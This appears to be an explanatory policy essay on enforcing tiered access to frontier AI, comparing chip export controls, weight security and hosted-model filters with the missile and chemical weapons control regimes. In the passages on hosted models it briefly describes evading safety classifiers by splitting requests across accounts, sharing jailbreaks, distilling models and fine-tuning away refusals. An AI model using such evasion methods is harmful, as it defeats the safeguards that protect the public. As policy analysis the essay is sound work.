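# Whether tiered access to frontier AI capabilities can be enforced

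## What is a tiered access regime, and what counts as enforcing it?

A tiered access regime is a scheme that grants different levels of access to a capability according to the country, the customer or the class of product. Governments have run such schemes for decades over missile parts and toxic chemicals. The United States extended the approach to artificial intelligence in October 2022, when it restricted sales to China of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. AI companies have built tiers of their own. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a London defence think tank, finds a precedent for them in 2019, when the developer OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages and shared it with selected partners. Today the tiers mostly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any given time. (US government texts of late 2026 write "super intelligence", or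 SI, where most people write AI.)

A regulation or a sign-up form can establish access tiers, but enforcing them means keeping people in the lower tiers from getting the restricted capabilities, or at least making them wait longer or pay more than they otherwise would.

### Sorting by country, by customer and by product

The most familiar way to sort is by country. The US chip rule of November 2026, for example, requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, Malaysia, Brazil and some other places, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

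Sorting by customer means giving some people or organisations access that others don't get. In June 2026 Anthropic, a US developer, offered one model under two names. The public got Fable 5, which had filters against dangerous uses. Mythos 5, which didn't have those filters, went to vetted organisations (roughly 200 in 15 countries, according to SoftwareSeni's *Anthropic's Two-Tier AI Strategy and the Governance Questions That Follow*). Schemes like this are called trusted access programmes.

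A regime can also sort by what the item is. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls on civilian and dual-use goods, made it easier to apply to sell certain chips to China, including Nvidia's H200. The rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP, the US measure of a chip's computing power, is roughly the number of trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes.

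Most proposals for AI mix these methods. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would let anyone use deliberately limited models anonymously, require users of stronger models to register, and reserve frontier models for vetted organisations and purposes. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of AI that can find and exploit software flaws, proposes promoting access to the least dangerous capabilities, managing access to more dangerous ones, and denying access to the most dangerous by default. Even at the strictest level, developers would still give some defenders access. On that view, a regime can fail either by letting attackers in or by leaving defenders unequipped.

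### The vocabulary of export control

In US practice, a licence is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for an export or other regulated activity. A licence exception lets an exporter go ahead without one under stated conditions. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* describes the end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the goods, who is often not the person who pays. BIS has licence applicants distinguish the purchaser, who makes the deal, from the intermediate consignee, such as a freight forwarder who takes possession along the way, and the ultimate consignee, who receives the goods and may or may not use them.

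Diversion occurs when a controlled item, or access to it, passes from an approved recipient to an unapproved one. Any party that handles the item or access along the way can divert it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, states that this risk remains even when the end user has been vetted and the destination is an ally with strong export controls.

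Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the applicant's case overcomes that presumption. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its merits, with no default answer. The choice of policy affects how many applications firms submit. When the Bureau of Industry and Security moved H200-class chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, it expected about 100 more applications a year, because firms are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval. The bureau kept the presumption of denial for sales of the same chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China.

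Lists of controlled goods go out of date, so most systems add a catch-all control, which covers unlisted items when someone knows or suspects a forbidden use. Under the European Union's dual-use regulation, an exporter needs authorisation for an unlisted item once the authorities have told it that the item may be meant for uses such as chemical or nuclear weapons. An exporter who already knows of such a use must notify the authorities, and member states may extend this duty to exporters who have grounds for suspicion. Catch-all controls depend on what the seller knows, and a seller may prefer not to find out. US rules therefore forbid exporters to "self-blind", but it is hard to prove that an exporter did so.

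### Chips, weights, hosted models and single abilities

The things a regime might control behave very differently once they have left the owner's hands.

Of the things a tiered access regime might restrict, chips are the most like ordinary contraband. A buyer cannot copy them, because making them takes an advanced factory. They also need space, cooling and a great deal of electricity, which inspectors can look for. But a seller cannot recover chips once they are in an uncooperative country.

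An AI model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on whatever a user feeds it. Its weights are the numbers that govern those operations. During training, developers run huge quantities of data through the program and adjust the weights until the outputs become useful, so the weights hold most of the value of the training. They are stored in a file, and as the Bureau of Industry and Security noted, a thief can copy stolen weights and send them anywhere in the world instantly. The original stays where it was, so the owner may not notice the theft, and no one can call the copies back. The developer's safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that stop a public model from giving dangerous help) don't protect a stolen copy well. Filters and monitoring run on the developer's own systems, so the thief doesn't get them with the file. Trained refusals do come with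 the file, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body of large AI developers, cites research in which a few dozen harmful training examples undid them.

The Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and, according to Morrison Foerster, removed the weights category from its control list in November 2026. Protection of the weights now depends largely on the developers' own security. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an AI evaluation group's comparison of twelve companies' policies, treats this security as a separate component from limits on access. There is little to protect in an open-weight model, because the developer has published the parameters for anyone to download and run. The Diffusion Rule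 exempted such models.

A hosted model stays on its developer's or a cloud company's computers, and users receive its answers over the internet without ever holding the weights. The provider can log each request and cut a customer off within minutes. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and according to RUSI the company ended up suspending access for everyone. A chip exporter has no comparable way to cut off a customer. But the provider of a hosted model cannot withdraw answers it has already given. A customer with enough accounts can collect enough answers to train another model to copy some of the hosted model's abilities, a process called distillation, without obtaining the weights.

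Finally, a provider can leave the model open to all and restrict particular abilities within it. Fable 5 worked this way. Providers usually do this with a classifier, a second program that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of verified medical researchers who get a version with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens, for vaccine work. The provider can tighten such a filter overnight, which makes recall easy. Tracing is harder than for a whole model because the provider has to watch individual conversations among millions. A user cannot directly copy an ability out of a hosted model, but can post a jailbreak, a form of words that gets past the safeguards, for others to use until the provider patches the gap.

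### Four tasks, and how each can fail

Whatever the object, enforcers have to classify the item, identify the recipient, detect a breach and respond to it.

In a hypothetical shipment, a company in a country to which chips can be exported without a licence orders 50 eight-chip servers from a US reseller. Each chip performs 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 16,000. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or above falls into the most tightly controlled US category.

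Classification fails if the reseller lists a weaker chip on the export papers, since a customs officer has little way to identify the chips inside a sealed crate. For H200-class sales to China, BIS requires an independent American laboratory to test the chips before export, though the laboratory may test only a sample from each batch.

Even if the papers are accurate, the company may have a Chinese parent, in which case the sale needed a licence. Guidance that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in 2026 confirms that the requirement depends on where the ultimate parent is headquartered as well as on the destination. The Bureau's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which smugglers can also read, lists warning signs for sellers, such as an unknown installation address or a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power to run the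 servers. Under the guidance, sellers should also check whether a new customer was founded after October 2022.

Detection comes after delivery, when the reseller mostly can't see what happens to the chips. The guidance recommends site visits or independent auditors as good practice. It advises extra scrutiny for data centres above 10 megawatts, but at ten kilowatts a server this order draws only half a megawatt. The chips could leave by truck a month later, or they could stay at the documented site while the company rents them over the internet to a developer in Beijing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the November rule as a response to such remote rentals.

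If BIS finds out, it can put the company on its Entity List, a blacklist that triggers licence requirements, and the government can seek penalties against the reseller. By then the company may have dissolved, and the chips are still running.

Enforcement can fail at other points when access depends on a user account. Suppose a man who wants to break into a hospital's network signs up to a hosted model as a freelance security tester. The provider must classify his requests, which are nearly identical to those honest testers send. He splits the job into innocent-looking steps and spreads them over several accounts, a tactic the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges as a weakness of classifiers built by prompting a language model. Identification fails if he has borrowed a real tester's documents, or if the real tester passed the check and then lent him the login. Lending the login is diversion in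 the traditional sense, except that a password is passed on instead of physical goods.

The provider has a record of everything the user typed, which is more than the chip seller gets. But a filter sensitive enough to catch him also stops many harmless users, and keeping logs long enough to find patterns later raises privacy objections. The provider can immediately block the answer, close the account and perhaps call the police, but the user can open another account the same evening and still has the attack code he got from the first.

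Wrongly refusing access is also an enforcement failure. If the provider had refused a genuine tester working for the hospital, the flaw would have stayed open for someone else to find. *Asymmetry by Design* argues that developers tend to judge access by the possible misuse and neglect the harm of refusing legitimate users.

### Denying, delaying, or raising the price

Whether the 400 chips count as a failure of enforcement depends on what the regime was for. If the aim was to keep the excluded party from ever getting a capability, a successful diversion on a useful scale is a failure. If the aim was delay, enforcement should be judged by how many months later the buyer got the chips than he would have on the open market. If the aim was to raise the cost, the buyer may have paid a middleman heavily for hardware without warranty or support, in which case the regime partly succeeded even though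 the chips got through.

Officials and researchers move between these standards, often without saying so. The Diffusion Rule was meant to keep the most advanced models from countries of concern, which is denial. Its drafters also made a case for delay, arguing that a staged spread would give time to understand each generation of models and build protections before the weights reached more countries. *Asymmetry by Design* concedes that restrictions cannot fully stop determined adversaries, who can use open models just behind the frontier, steal an advanced one or build their own. Its scheme therefore depends on giving defenders a head start, which helps only if they use it to patch their systems. Making access more expensive or difficult works best against people with little money or patience. A lone criminal may give up at an identity check that an intelligence service could easily pass.

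How much leakage a regime can bear depends on whether the thing copies. Suppose 50 approved buyers each hold one rocket engine, and each has a 2 per cent chance of losing it to diversion in a given year. On average one engine goes missing. That is bad, but the thief has one engine, which he can fire or take apart, and he still needs the rest of a missile and people who can build it. Now suppose 50 approved organisations each hold a copy of a model's weights, with the same 2 per cent risk. One loss is enough to put the whole model in the wrong hands, and the chance of at least one loss is

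1 − (1 − 0.02)^50 ≈ 0.64,

or nearly two in three. To bring that below 5 per cent, each holder would have to cut its yearly risk to about one in a thousand. The sum assumes that the losses are independent, which is generous if all 50 run the same flawed software.

The contrast is somewhat overstated, since missile designs are as easy to copy as model weights, and a thief with a frontier model still needs chips to run it. Stolen weights also become outdated as better models appear, so a leak that defeats a policy meant to deny access may do less harm to a policy meant only to delay it.

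Chips are more like the rocket engine, because the harm grows with the number that escape control. The Diffusion Rule therefore let small orders through to most countries with a notice to BIS and kept its strictest treatment for quantities large enough to train a frontier model. For China, however, the bureau had already concluded that even small numbers could help the military. Hosted access is the hardest to classify. One bad account gives its holder only what he can extract before the provider closes it, which is probably tolerable for most uses. But if he extracts working attack code, or enough answers to distil the model, he has something he can copy.

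## Have the missile regime's two categories held?

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an arrangement among 35 governments to restrict exports of missiles, drones and the parts and machinery for making them. Its members sort these goods into a strict category and a looser one. After nearly forty years, the strict category has held up fairly well for complete ballistic missiles, at least among members. It has largely failed to hold for drones. The United States, which had done the most to set up the regime, loosened the restrictions on them.

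Canada, France, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany announced the regime in April 1987 after four years of secret talks. They chose not to write a treaty. As Brockmann, Bromley and Héau explain in *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads* (2022), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, the members share a set of guidelines and a list of controlled items. They can change either only by consensus, so one objection blocks an amendment. The regime has no secretariat and no inspectors, and the French foreign ministry passes messages between members. Each government grants or refuses licences under its own law, and the regime provides no penalty if a government licenses something it shouldn't.

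### Where the line runs

Category I consists of complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, together with their major subsystems, such as rocket stages and guidance sets. Members apply a "strong presumption to deny" to these exports, whatever the buyer says they are for. The MTCR's *Guidelines for transfer* allow exceptions only on "rare occasions", and only after the buyer's government has given binding assurances about use and resale. A factory for Category I goods can turn its buyer into a supplier, and members do not authorise transfers of these factories at all "until further notice".

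Category II covers propellants, flight instruments, test equipment and other goods that mostly have civilian uses too. Since the early 1990s it has also covered complete missiles that can fly 300 km with a lighter payload. Members normally judge these exports case by case. But if a government concludes that the buyer wants the item to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, the strong presumption of denial applies, however small the missile. According to *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector, 2018), members added this rule after inspectors found that Iraq had designed chemical and biological warheads for various missiles.

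The two numbers go back to a Pentagon working group that met in June 1983. Richard Speier, one of the American negotiators, explains how the group chose them in an account reprinted in *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a 2025 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS. A specialist at a US nuclear weapons laboratory had estimated that the lightest warhead a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kg, and the group chose 500 kg, near the bottom of that range. It based the 300 km figure on Korea, the most compact theatre in which it expected such missiles to appear.

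The threshold looks easy to check, but a missile's range depends on what it carries. Suppose a missile weighs 1,200 kg empty, burns 2,100 kg of propellant and expels its exhaust at 2,300 metres a second. Its maker advertises it with an 800 kg warhead, so it weighs 4,100 kg at launch and 2,000 kg when the fuel runs out. Ignoring air resistance, and gravity while the engine burns, its final speed is

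v = 2,300 × ln(4,100 / 2,000) ≈ 1,650 metres a second.

At a launch angle of 45 degrees, a projectile with that speed travels about v²/g, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. This gives a range of 278 km, just short of the 300 km threshold. With a 500 kg warhead, the two weights fall to 3,800 and 1,700 kg, the final speed rises to 1,850 metres per second, and the range increases to 349 km. The lighter warhead therefore moves the missile into Category I without any change to the engine.

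The United States and China disagreed for years over whether to judge China's M-11 missile by its stated range of 280 km. As Bowen recounts in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (1997), American officials argued that with a smaller warhead it could fly more than 300 km and still carry over 500 kg. In 1994 China accepted the American reading, under which a missile is judged by the range and payload it could achieve rather than those its maker advertises.

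Specialists still disagree about whether the Scud, the Soviet missile that had spread most widely by 1987, exceeds the regime's threshold. CSIS counts it as over, while Bowen gives the Scud-B a range of 280 km, which puts it under. In the 2012 assessment *Stemming the Spread of Missiles*, Karp says the negotiators wrote the rules to avoid a confrontation over Scuds, because about a dozen countries already had them.

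### What became of the missile programmes

The regime's first serious test, Argentina's Condor II rocket, began badly. The rocket had a planned range of 800 to 1,000 km, and Argentina said it was for launching satellites. In July 1988 American intelligence reported that the real aim was to supply Egypt and Iraq with 200 missiles each. Much of the technology came from companies in Western Europe. Some were in Sweden and Switzerland, which hadn't joined the regime, and others were in member states whose governments had been more interested in promoting exports than in checking them.

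Argentina cancelled the Condor II missile in 1990, which Bowen attributes largely to the members' embargo and American diplomatic pressure. The United States had pressed Italy and West Germany to tighten their controls. By January 1993, fifteen more countries had joined the regime, including Sweden and Switzerland. Technical experts compared national control lists and found that members were not controlling the same items and had never defined a "production facility", the one thing they had agreed never to export.

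In 1994 the members agreed to consult one another before selling any listed item that another member had refused to sell. This "no undercut" rule works only if members report their refusals promptly. A 2002 audit by the US Government Accountability Office found that 65 per cent of members were not reporting promptly, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime*. A buyer refused by one member could therefore try another that did not know about the refusal. The members have since replaced paper notices with a protected electronic system, but the association says slow reporting continued after the audit.

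Several countries gave up missiles or rockets partly to join. South Africa ended its satellite-launcher programme before it became a member in 1995, and Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic destroyed old missiles. Brazil was able to keep its satellite launcher, which the embargo had brought almost to a standstill, because the Clinton administration stopped requiring applicants to abandon civilian rockets in 1993. Brazil joined in 1995 and became eligible to import parts for the launcher. Since much of the technology for launching satellites also works for ballistic missiles, some critics complained that the regime was becoming a "missile supermarket".

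Countries with more bargaining power conceded less. Russia kept its long-range arsenal, Ukraine reserved the right to produce missiles, and India joined in 2016 without eliminating anything. Russia had also tested the rule on production technology by contracting to supply India's space agency with rocket engines and the means of making them. After the United States imposed sanctions, Russia promised in 1993 to send only the engines. Bowen cites later reports that it kept sending the technology and completed 60 to 80 per cent of the transfers.

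China's dealings with Pakistan followed a similar pattern. The United States sanctioned Chinese organisations for supplying M-11 technology, then lifted the sanctions in 1992 in return for a written promise to observe the guidelines. It later imposed new sanctions over M-11 sales and lifted those in 1994 in return for another promise. By August 1996, China was reportedly helping Pakistan build an M-11 factory. Spector nevertheless lists China's "decision not to transfer" the M-11 among the regime's successes. That is hard to accept, since Karp states that China supplied the missiles themselves in 1992 and 1993. The sanctions and promises may have done more to limit later sales of complete missiles. By 2012, in Karp's assessment, China no longer appeared to be selling complete large ballistic missiles, though parts from Chinese firms still reached Iran.

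North Korea made no such promises. It sold Scuds, and equipment for making them, to Iran and Syria, and later supplied the longer-range Nodong missile to Iran and Pakistan. American sanctions had little effect on a country that was already under a broad embargo and badly needed the income. Its missile exports fell sharply after the early 1990s, but Karp cites research by the analyst Joshua Pollack that attributes the fall more to a lack of buyers than to export controls. North Korea was also less self-sufficient than outsiders had assumed. In 2010 it displayed a missile apparently derived from a Soviet submarine-launched one, and later analysis suggested that its exports too had relied on supplies from Russia, which joined the regime in 1995.

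### How much credit the regime deserves

Spector and Karp both think the regime worked. Spector notes that in 2018 ten states had both weapons of mass destruction and missiles above the threshold, a smaller group had only the missiles, and the great majority of countries had neither. Karp notes that roughly a dozen countries were actively considering intercontinental missiles in the late 1980s, but by 2012 he could name only four candidates.

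*Looking Back*, Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu's essay in Arms Control Today for the regime's twentieth anniversary, attributes many of the same cancellations to other causes. Argentina, Brazil, Libya and South Africa had gone through political change, and their regions had become safer. Egypt was receiving about $2 billion a year in American aid and had made peace with Israel. Iraq left the Condor project to build its own missiles, and it took a war and years of UN inspections to stop it. Sidhu also argues that the regime encouraged some programmes. Indian officials cited foreign embargoes to justify making missile components at home, and countries that learned to build missiles this way could later sell them.

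The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Spector concedes that outside events helped with virtually every success, and he claims only that the regime gave diplomats a standard to press for when an opportunity arose. Sidhu accepts that the embargo contributed in the strongest cases. They still disagree about how much credit the regime deserves, and counting missiles can't settle that because nobody can observe the same decades without the regime.

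The best evidence for the regime comes from programmes that stalled while their governments still wanted them. Brazil's launcher programme, for example, stopped for lack of foreign technology and money. India's missile programme continued, but Bowen judges that it would have got much further by 1997 without the embargo. Alberque and Wright (2021) similarly conclude in *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* that members can delay a programme and make it more expensive, but that a state willing to pay will probably succeed. By that account, the regime has been reasonably good at slowing programmes down but poor at preventing them.

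The regime has done worse with cruise missiles, which are in effect small pilotless aircraft and share much of their technology with ordinary planes. Alberque and Wright count three states with cruise missiles in 1987 and 23 in 2021.

### Designing up to the line and selling over it

When a threshold is fixed, manufacturers know exactly how much capability they can build without crossing it. India and Russia advertised a range of 290 km for their joint BrahMos cruise missile when Russia belonged to the regime and India did not. Its warhead weighs much less than 500 kg, so the relevant limit was the Category II one for complete missiles. After India joined in 2016, the two countries began testing versions that fly well beyond 300 km. South Korea built up to the threshold under an agreement with the United States. When it joined the regime in 2001, it accepted an American condition that ballistic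 missiles using US technology would fly no further than 300 km with a 500 kg payload. The United States raised the range limit to 800 km in 2012 and dropped the last limits in 2021.

Members have also sold missiles that meet, or arguably meet, the Category I threshold to countries they trust. In the late 1990s Britain and France agreed to supply the United Arab Emirates with the Black Shaheen, an export version of their Storm Shadow cruise missile. The United States objected that it belonged in Category I, but the decision was up to the two governments, and they went ahead. In 2021 the United States decided to supply Australia with Tomahawk cruise missiles, which can carry 500 kg more than 1,000 km. Brockmann and colleagues found no member that had publicly questioned whether this fitted the guidelines. They also count 13 states that exported newly built missiles with ranges above 280 km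 between 1987 and 2021, and eight of those states are members today. Some of the sales may have come before the seller joined, or gone to fellow members. Still, the presumption of denial seems to have become much weaker when the buyer is an ally.

### How the United States moved drones out of Category I

By the 2010s many large surveillance drones could carry 500 kg for 300 km, which put them in the same category as ballistic missiles. In March 2018 the United States proposed that members treat drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as Category II. The proposal excluded cruise missiles. Ford (2020), the State Department official then responsible for the policy, recounts the history in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*. Members discussed the idea at five technical meetings and two full plenaries, and American negotiators revised it repeatedly, but the members never reached consensus. Brockmann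 and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to Russia.

On 24 July 2020 the United States, acting alone, said it would treat the presumption against Category I exports as overcome for drones slower than 800 km/h. Officials would still judge each sale on its merits and refuse to export production facilities. Ford argued that evidence can overcome a presumption, as it can the presumption of innocence, and that other members had wrongly come to treat this one as a ban. He is right that a presumption can be overcome, but the guidelines allow Category I sales only on rare occasions. A government that declares the presumption overcome in advance for a whole class of product has in practice moved that class into Category II.

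The Biden administration kept this policy, and in January 2025 it added another that depended on the buyer. *New guidance for missile technology exports*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that the president told agencies to be more flexible about exporting certain Category I missiles, drones and space launchers to partners with strong export controls. Complete production facilities remained off limits.

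On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports case by case under its general policy on arms sales, much as it does fighter aircraft exports. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that this would clear the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones. In the CSIS panel discussion *MTCR Reform* (2025), the missile specialist Tom Karako described the new policy as treating all drones as aircraft. If officials apply it that way, the 800 km/h threshold, which the United States had introduced because the 1987 numbers were out of date, lasted about five years.

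Supporters of these changes argue partly that the 1987 definition covers the wrong things. A slow surveillance drone can meet it without being a plausible way to deliver a nuclear weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) notes that RAND studies in 2014 and 2018 played down the danger of buyers turning drones into cruise missiles. Supporters also argue that American refusals send buyers to sellers who impose fewer conditions (restrictions on AI models face the same objection). CSIS gives the example of Ukraine, which was flying Turkish drones and not American ones when Russia invaded in February 2022. But Turkey has belonged to the regime since 1997 and was supposed to be following the same guidelines as the United States, which weakens the example.

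The main objection is that an exception for drones sets a precedent. In February 2018 Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned that it could legitimise a later exception for ballistic and cruise missiles with conventional warheads, since armies were increasingly using those in ordinary wars too. Karako now makes nearly that argument in the CSIS brief, calling the 2025 drone policy insufficient and proposing a presumption of approval for close allies that want to buy or build long-range missiles. This is a think tank's proposal, not government policy, but it suggests that Van Diepen had a point. Alberque and Wright likewise expected the American reinterpretation to start a wider drift away from the presumption of denial. Karako replies that the United States still attaches many conditions to sales of fighter aircraft, so drones would not be exported unchecked. That is true,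 but those conditions restrict how a buyer may use a drone without presuming that the sale should be denied.

The old rule's cost to American firms depends on what other suppliers will sell. The Congressional Research Service cites reports of Category I drone exports by China and the United Arab Emirates, neither of which belongs to the regime. China does have its own controls, and in October 2026 it announced revised rules that require exporters to have a licence for specified drones, drone engines, autopilots and related technology, as Xinhua reports in *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). A commerce ministry spokesperson said that officials would approve applications that met the requirements, so the new rules may do little to reduce the sales that American officials complain about.

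## Have the chemical weapons schedules held?

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules. It took effect in April 1997, and 193 states belong to it. The schedules have worked fairly well for large factories in countries whose governments report truthfully. They have done much less to stop governments that lie, traders who falsify their papers, or killers who need only a few grams.

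The treaty's inspectorate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Member governments collect figures from their chemical companies and send them to the OPCW every year, and its inspectors visit some of the sites.

### How the schedules sort chemicals

The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* places chemicals in three schedules according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 is for weapons, their close chemical relatives and their final-stage ingredients (precursors), where these have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 is for other toxic chemicals and precursors that industry doesn't make in bulk. Schedule 3 is for chemicals that industry may make in bulk, even if armies have used them as weapons. The OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) gives the example of mustard gas, which is in Schedule 1. One of its precursors, thiodiglycol,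 is also used in textiles and is in Schedule 2. Thionyl chloride, a common industrial chemical, is in Schedule 3.

The limits come from the treaty's Verification Annex:

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on a country's holdings | 1 tonne for the whole schedule | None | None |
| Yearly amount that triggers a declaration | 100 g for research or medicine; any amount for protective work | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 30 tonnes |
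| Yearly amount that makes a site liable to inspection | As for declaration | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Exports to non-members | No | No, since April 2000 | Yes, with an end-use certificate |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, a country may keep its permitted tonne of these chemicals only for research, medicine or protection, such as testing gas masks. It must make most of them at one small facility with no reaction vessel larger than 100 litres. It may approve other sites to make up to 10 kg a year each, but only one of these may make them for protection. A member can send Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member, which can't pass them on, and both governments must notify the OPCW 30 days ahead. In 1999 members dropped the 30-day wait for medical shipments of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin,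 a natural toxin.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* has three sets of thresholds because the schedule covers both toxic chemicals and precursors. The lowest applies to BZ, an incapacitating agent, the middle one to other toxic chemicals, and the highest to precursors such as thiodiglycol. Governments must count what each site produces, processes or consumes under Schedule 2, but only what it produces under Schedule 3, so a factory that buys 500 tonnes of thionyl chloride and uses it all has nothing to declare under Schedule 3.

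A government that exports Schedule 3 chemicals to a country outside the treaty must first get a certificate from the recipient's government. In it, the recipient's government names the end users and promises that they will use the chemicals only for permitted purposes and won't pass them on. The exporter has to trust that promise, but only four UN members are still outside the treaty: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan.

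### A plant making 50 tonnes, and the same plant at 250

Suppose a plant makes 50 tonnes of thionyl chloride a year and is the only plant on its site. Since this is above 30 tonnes, the company must report to its government. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* requires the government to declare the coming year's production to the OPCW at least 60 days before the year begins, and the past year's within 90 days of its end. The declarations give the owner, the address, the plant's main activities and the purpose of the production. They give the tonnage only as a range, in this case 30 to 200 tonnes. The site isn't subject to routine inspection.

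At 250 tonnes, the declared range becomes 200 to 1,000 tonnes, and the site enters a pool from which the OPCW picks sites for inspection at random, with some weighting for geography and risk. If the site is picked, the government gets at least 120 hours' notice. Inspectors normally have 24 hours on site to check that the declaration is accurate and that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there. They may take samples, but they need the government's agreement to see records. At a Schedule 2 site, they would have a right to see relevant records, could stay for 96 hours and would have to give only 48 hours' notice.

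A company could stay under the threshold by splitting its production between sites. The UK government's *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025) tells companies to add up the output of all the plants on a site, but two sites making 25 tonnes each would both fall below the threshold. Companies have less reason to do this than missile makers had to build a missile with an advertised range of 290 km, because a missile maker who crosses the threshold may lose the sale, while a chemical company only has to fill in a form and perhaps host inspectors for a day.

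### The ban behind the lists

The treaty's ban doesn't depend on the schedules, because a list can't include poisons unknown to its drafters, and water companies need chlorine, which armies have used as a weapon since the First World War. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that, under the general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical or precursor is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. For example, police may use tear gas to control a riot, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare.

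This closes a gap in the missile regime. A chemist can't make a nerve agent legal by changing a few atoms so that it no longer matches the list. The quantity test also helps officials judge intent, which they can't observe directly. For example, a university with ten tonnes of a nerve agent precursor would struggle to argue that it was for teaching.

But inspectors can't use the criterion to decide where to look. Declarations and routine inspections depend on lists and tonnages, so a secret laboratory making an unlisted poison breaks the law without appearing in anyone's records. The treaty partly makes up for this by covering ordinary chemical plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities* requires governments to report sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals, or more than 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus,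 sulphur or fluorine. The OPCW inspects such plants because many could switch to making weapons.

Intent is also hard to prove in court. Newsday reports that five Iranians injured by Iraqi mustard gas in the 1980s sued two companies in a Dutch civil court over thionyl chloride sold to Iraq. The court cleared one company because the company hadn't known what the chemical was for, and held the other liable after it failed to appear.

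### The Australia Group's shared lists

The treaty restricts trade with non-members, but a member can secretly make weapons from chemicals and equipment it buys openly. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement like the MTCR, tries to prevent this through export controls. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) traces the group to a UN investigation of the Iran–Iraq war, which found that Iraq had bought chemicals and equipment from several Western states. Fifteen countries founded the group in 1985, and 42 countries and the European Union now take part. Their five common control lists cover chemical precursors, chemical plant equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens, and plant pathogens.

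Each government makes its own licensing decisions. Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), a government should refuse an export if it judges that the goods are for a weapons programme or carry a "significant risk of diversion". Governments also apply a catch-all control to unlisted goods.

Like the missile regime, the group has a "no undercut" rule, but the rule has large gaps. A member must consult before approving a sale that another member has refused, but the country that refused has no veto. The rule also covers only essentially identical exports to the same consignee, so a buyer may get around it by using a new front company. It doesn't cover refusals under catch-all controls, so if France refuses to sell an unlisted solvent because it suspects a weapons programme, Italy can approve the same sale without consulting France.

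The Australia Group has been better at updating its lists than the other export control regimes, according to Brockmann. It is also the only one without Russia, which helped block the American proposal on drones in the MTCR. Still, it needs consensus and meets at most twice a year, and Brockmann finds no major reform in the past decade. Many countries outside the group copy its lists.

### Two diversions

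Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Iraq 1,116 tonnes of thiodiglycol in 20 shipments between 1985 and early 1988. Iraq made it into mustard gas, which it used against Iranians and against Kurds in northern Iraq. The Dutch appeal judgment, quoted in *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (European Court of Human Rights, 2010), found that all other suppliers had stopped by the end of 1984 and that Iraq then depended entirely on him. The Hague District Court (2010) used an estimate that Iraq imported 3,225 tonnes during the 1980s, so other suppliers had probably provided about 2,100 tonnes before they stopped. Controls and international pressure had stopped the other suppliers, but van Anraat's shipments were enough to keep the programme going.

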